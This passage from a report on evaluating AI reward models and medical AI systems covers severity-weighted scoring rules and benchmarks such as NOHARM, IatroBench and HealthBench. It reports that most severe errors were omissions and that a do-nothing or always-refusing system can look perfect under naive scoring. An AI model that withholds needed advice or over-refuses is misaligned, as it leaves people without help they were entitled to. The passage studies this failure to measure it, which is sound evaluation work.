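∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The weight now belongs to the threshold z. Applied to harm, the score asks of every answer, harmless or not, how well the model predicted whether the harm would exceed each level, and gives the questions about severe levels more weight. An honest probability has the lowest expected penalty on each question, so no set of weights can make exaggeration pay.

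In the simulation, with all the weight on the highest 5% of the range, this score is 0.018 for the well-informed forecaster, 0.019 for the one who always reports the average, and 0.575 for the extremist. The order is right again, but the first two scores are almost equal, while the unweighted version separates them clearly, at 0.46 and 0.57. In several experiments, statistical tests based on weighted scores like this were no better at identifying the better forecast than tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score. Emphasising the extremes discards much of the information in ordinary cases, just as cost weights do.

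These scores require a forecast covering the whole range of harm, but most reward models produce a single number. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later proposed one.

### Severity in medical evaluations

Medical researchers have gone further than reward-model researchers in scoring mistakes by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) describes NOHARM, a benchmark that tests AI systems' advice on 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. Across these cases, physicians reviewed 4,249 possible actions, and three of them rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9.

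Physicians rate each action on a scale from 1 to 9. A doctor should take an action rated 7 or higher, so leaving it out is an error. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is also an error. Errors are more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale: mild at 3 and 7, moderate at 2 and 8, and severe at 1 and 9. The weights avoid the forecaster's dilemma because the physicians rate the actions, not what later happened to a patient.

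The benchmark's main score combines precision, the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. More severe errors count for more in both. A separate measure, the share of cases with a potentially severe error, ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 24 AI systems. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of these systems. A score that counted only bad recommendations would have rated a system that recommended nothing as perfect. A reward-model benchmark could make the same comparison by including a model that always scores refusals above other responses.

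An error counts as severe only if all three physicians call it severe; otherwise it drops by one level. This guards against one alarmed rater dominating the score, but it also downgrades some errors that are in fact severe. If each physician independently recognised a severe error 80% of the time, only 51% of severe errors would keep that label.

A language model matches each system's advice to the rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Having language models assign the severity ratings would be riskier. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of models for judging medical harm, cites a study in which agreement between different models' absolute scores was about 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

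Averages over severity grades can still hide the worst case. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from what a medical answer leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. Across nine harm-reduction scenarios, Llama 4 averaged 2.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8, but GPT-5.2 received the only 4. That grade is probably based on a single answer. In another scenario, where grades were averaged over five answers, GPT-5.2 scored 3.2 and Llama 4 scored 2.0.

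HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians, can be used to check for bad answers by sampling each prompt repeatedly. Its worst-of-k score takes the lowest score among k answers to each prompt and averages these over all prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on the standard average, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When only the worst of 16 answers counts, o3's score drops by a third, which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) treats as a sign of fragility in critical situations.

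Testers could score a reward model by drawing k separate batches of candidate answers for each critical prompt, letting the reward model choose one answer from each batch, and recording the most harmful of its k choices. The rarer a failure is, the larger k must be to reveal it reliably. If the reward model chooses a dangerous answer to a prompt 1% of the time, 16 batches have only a 15% chance of producing such a choice.
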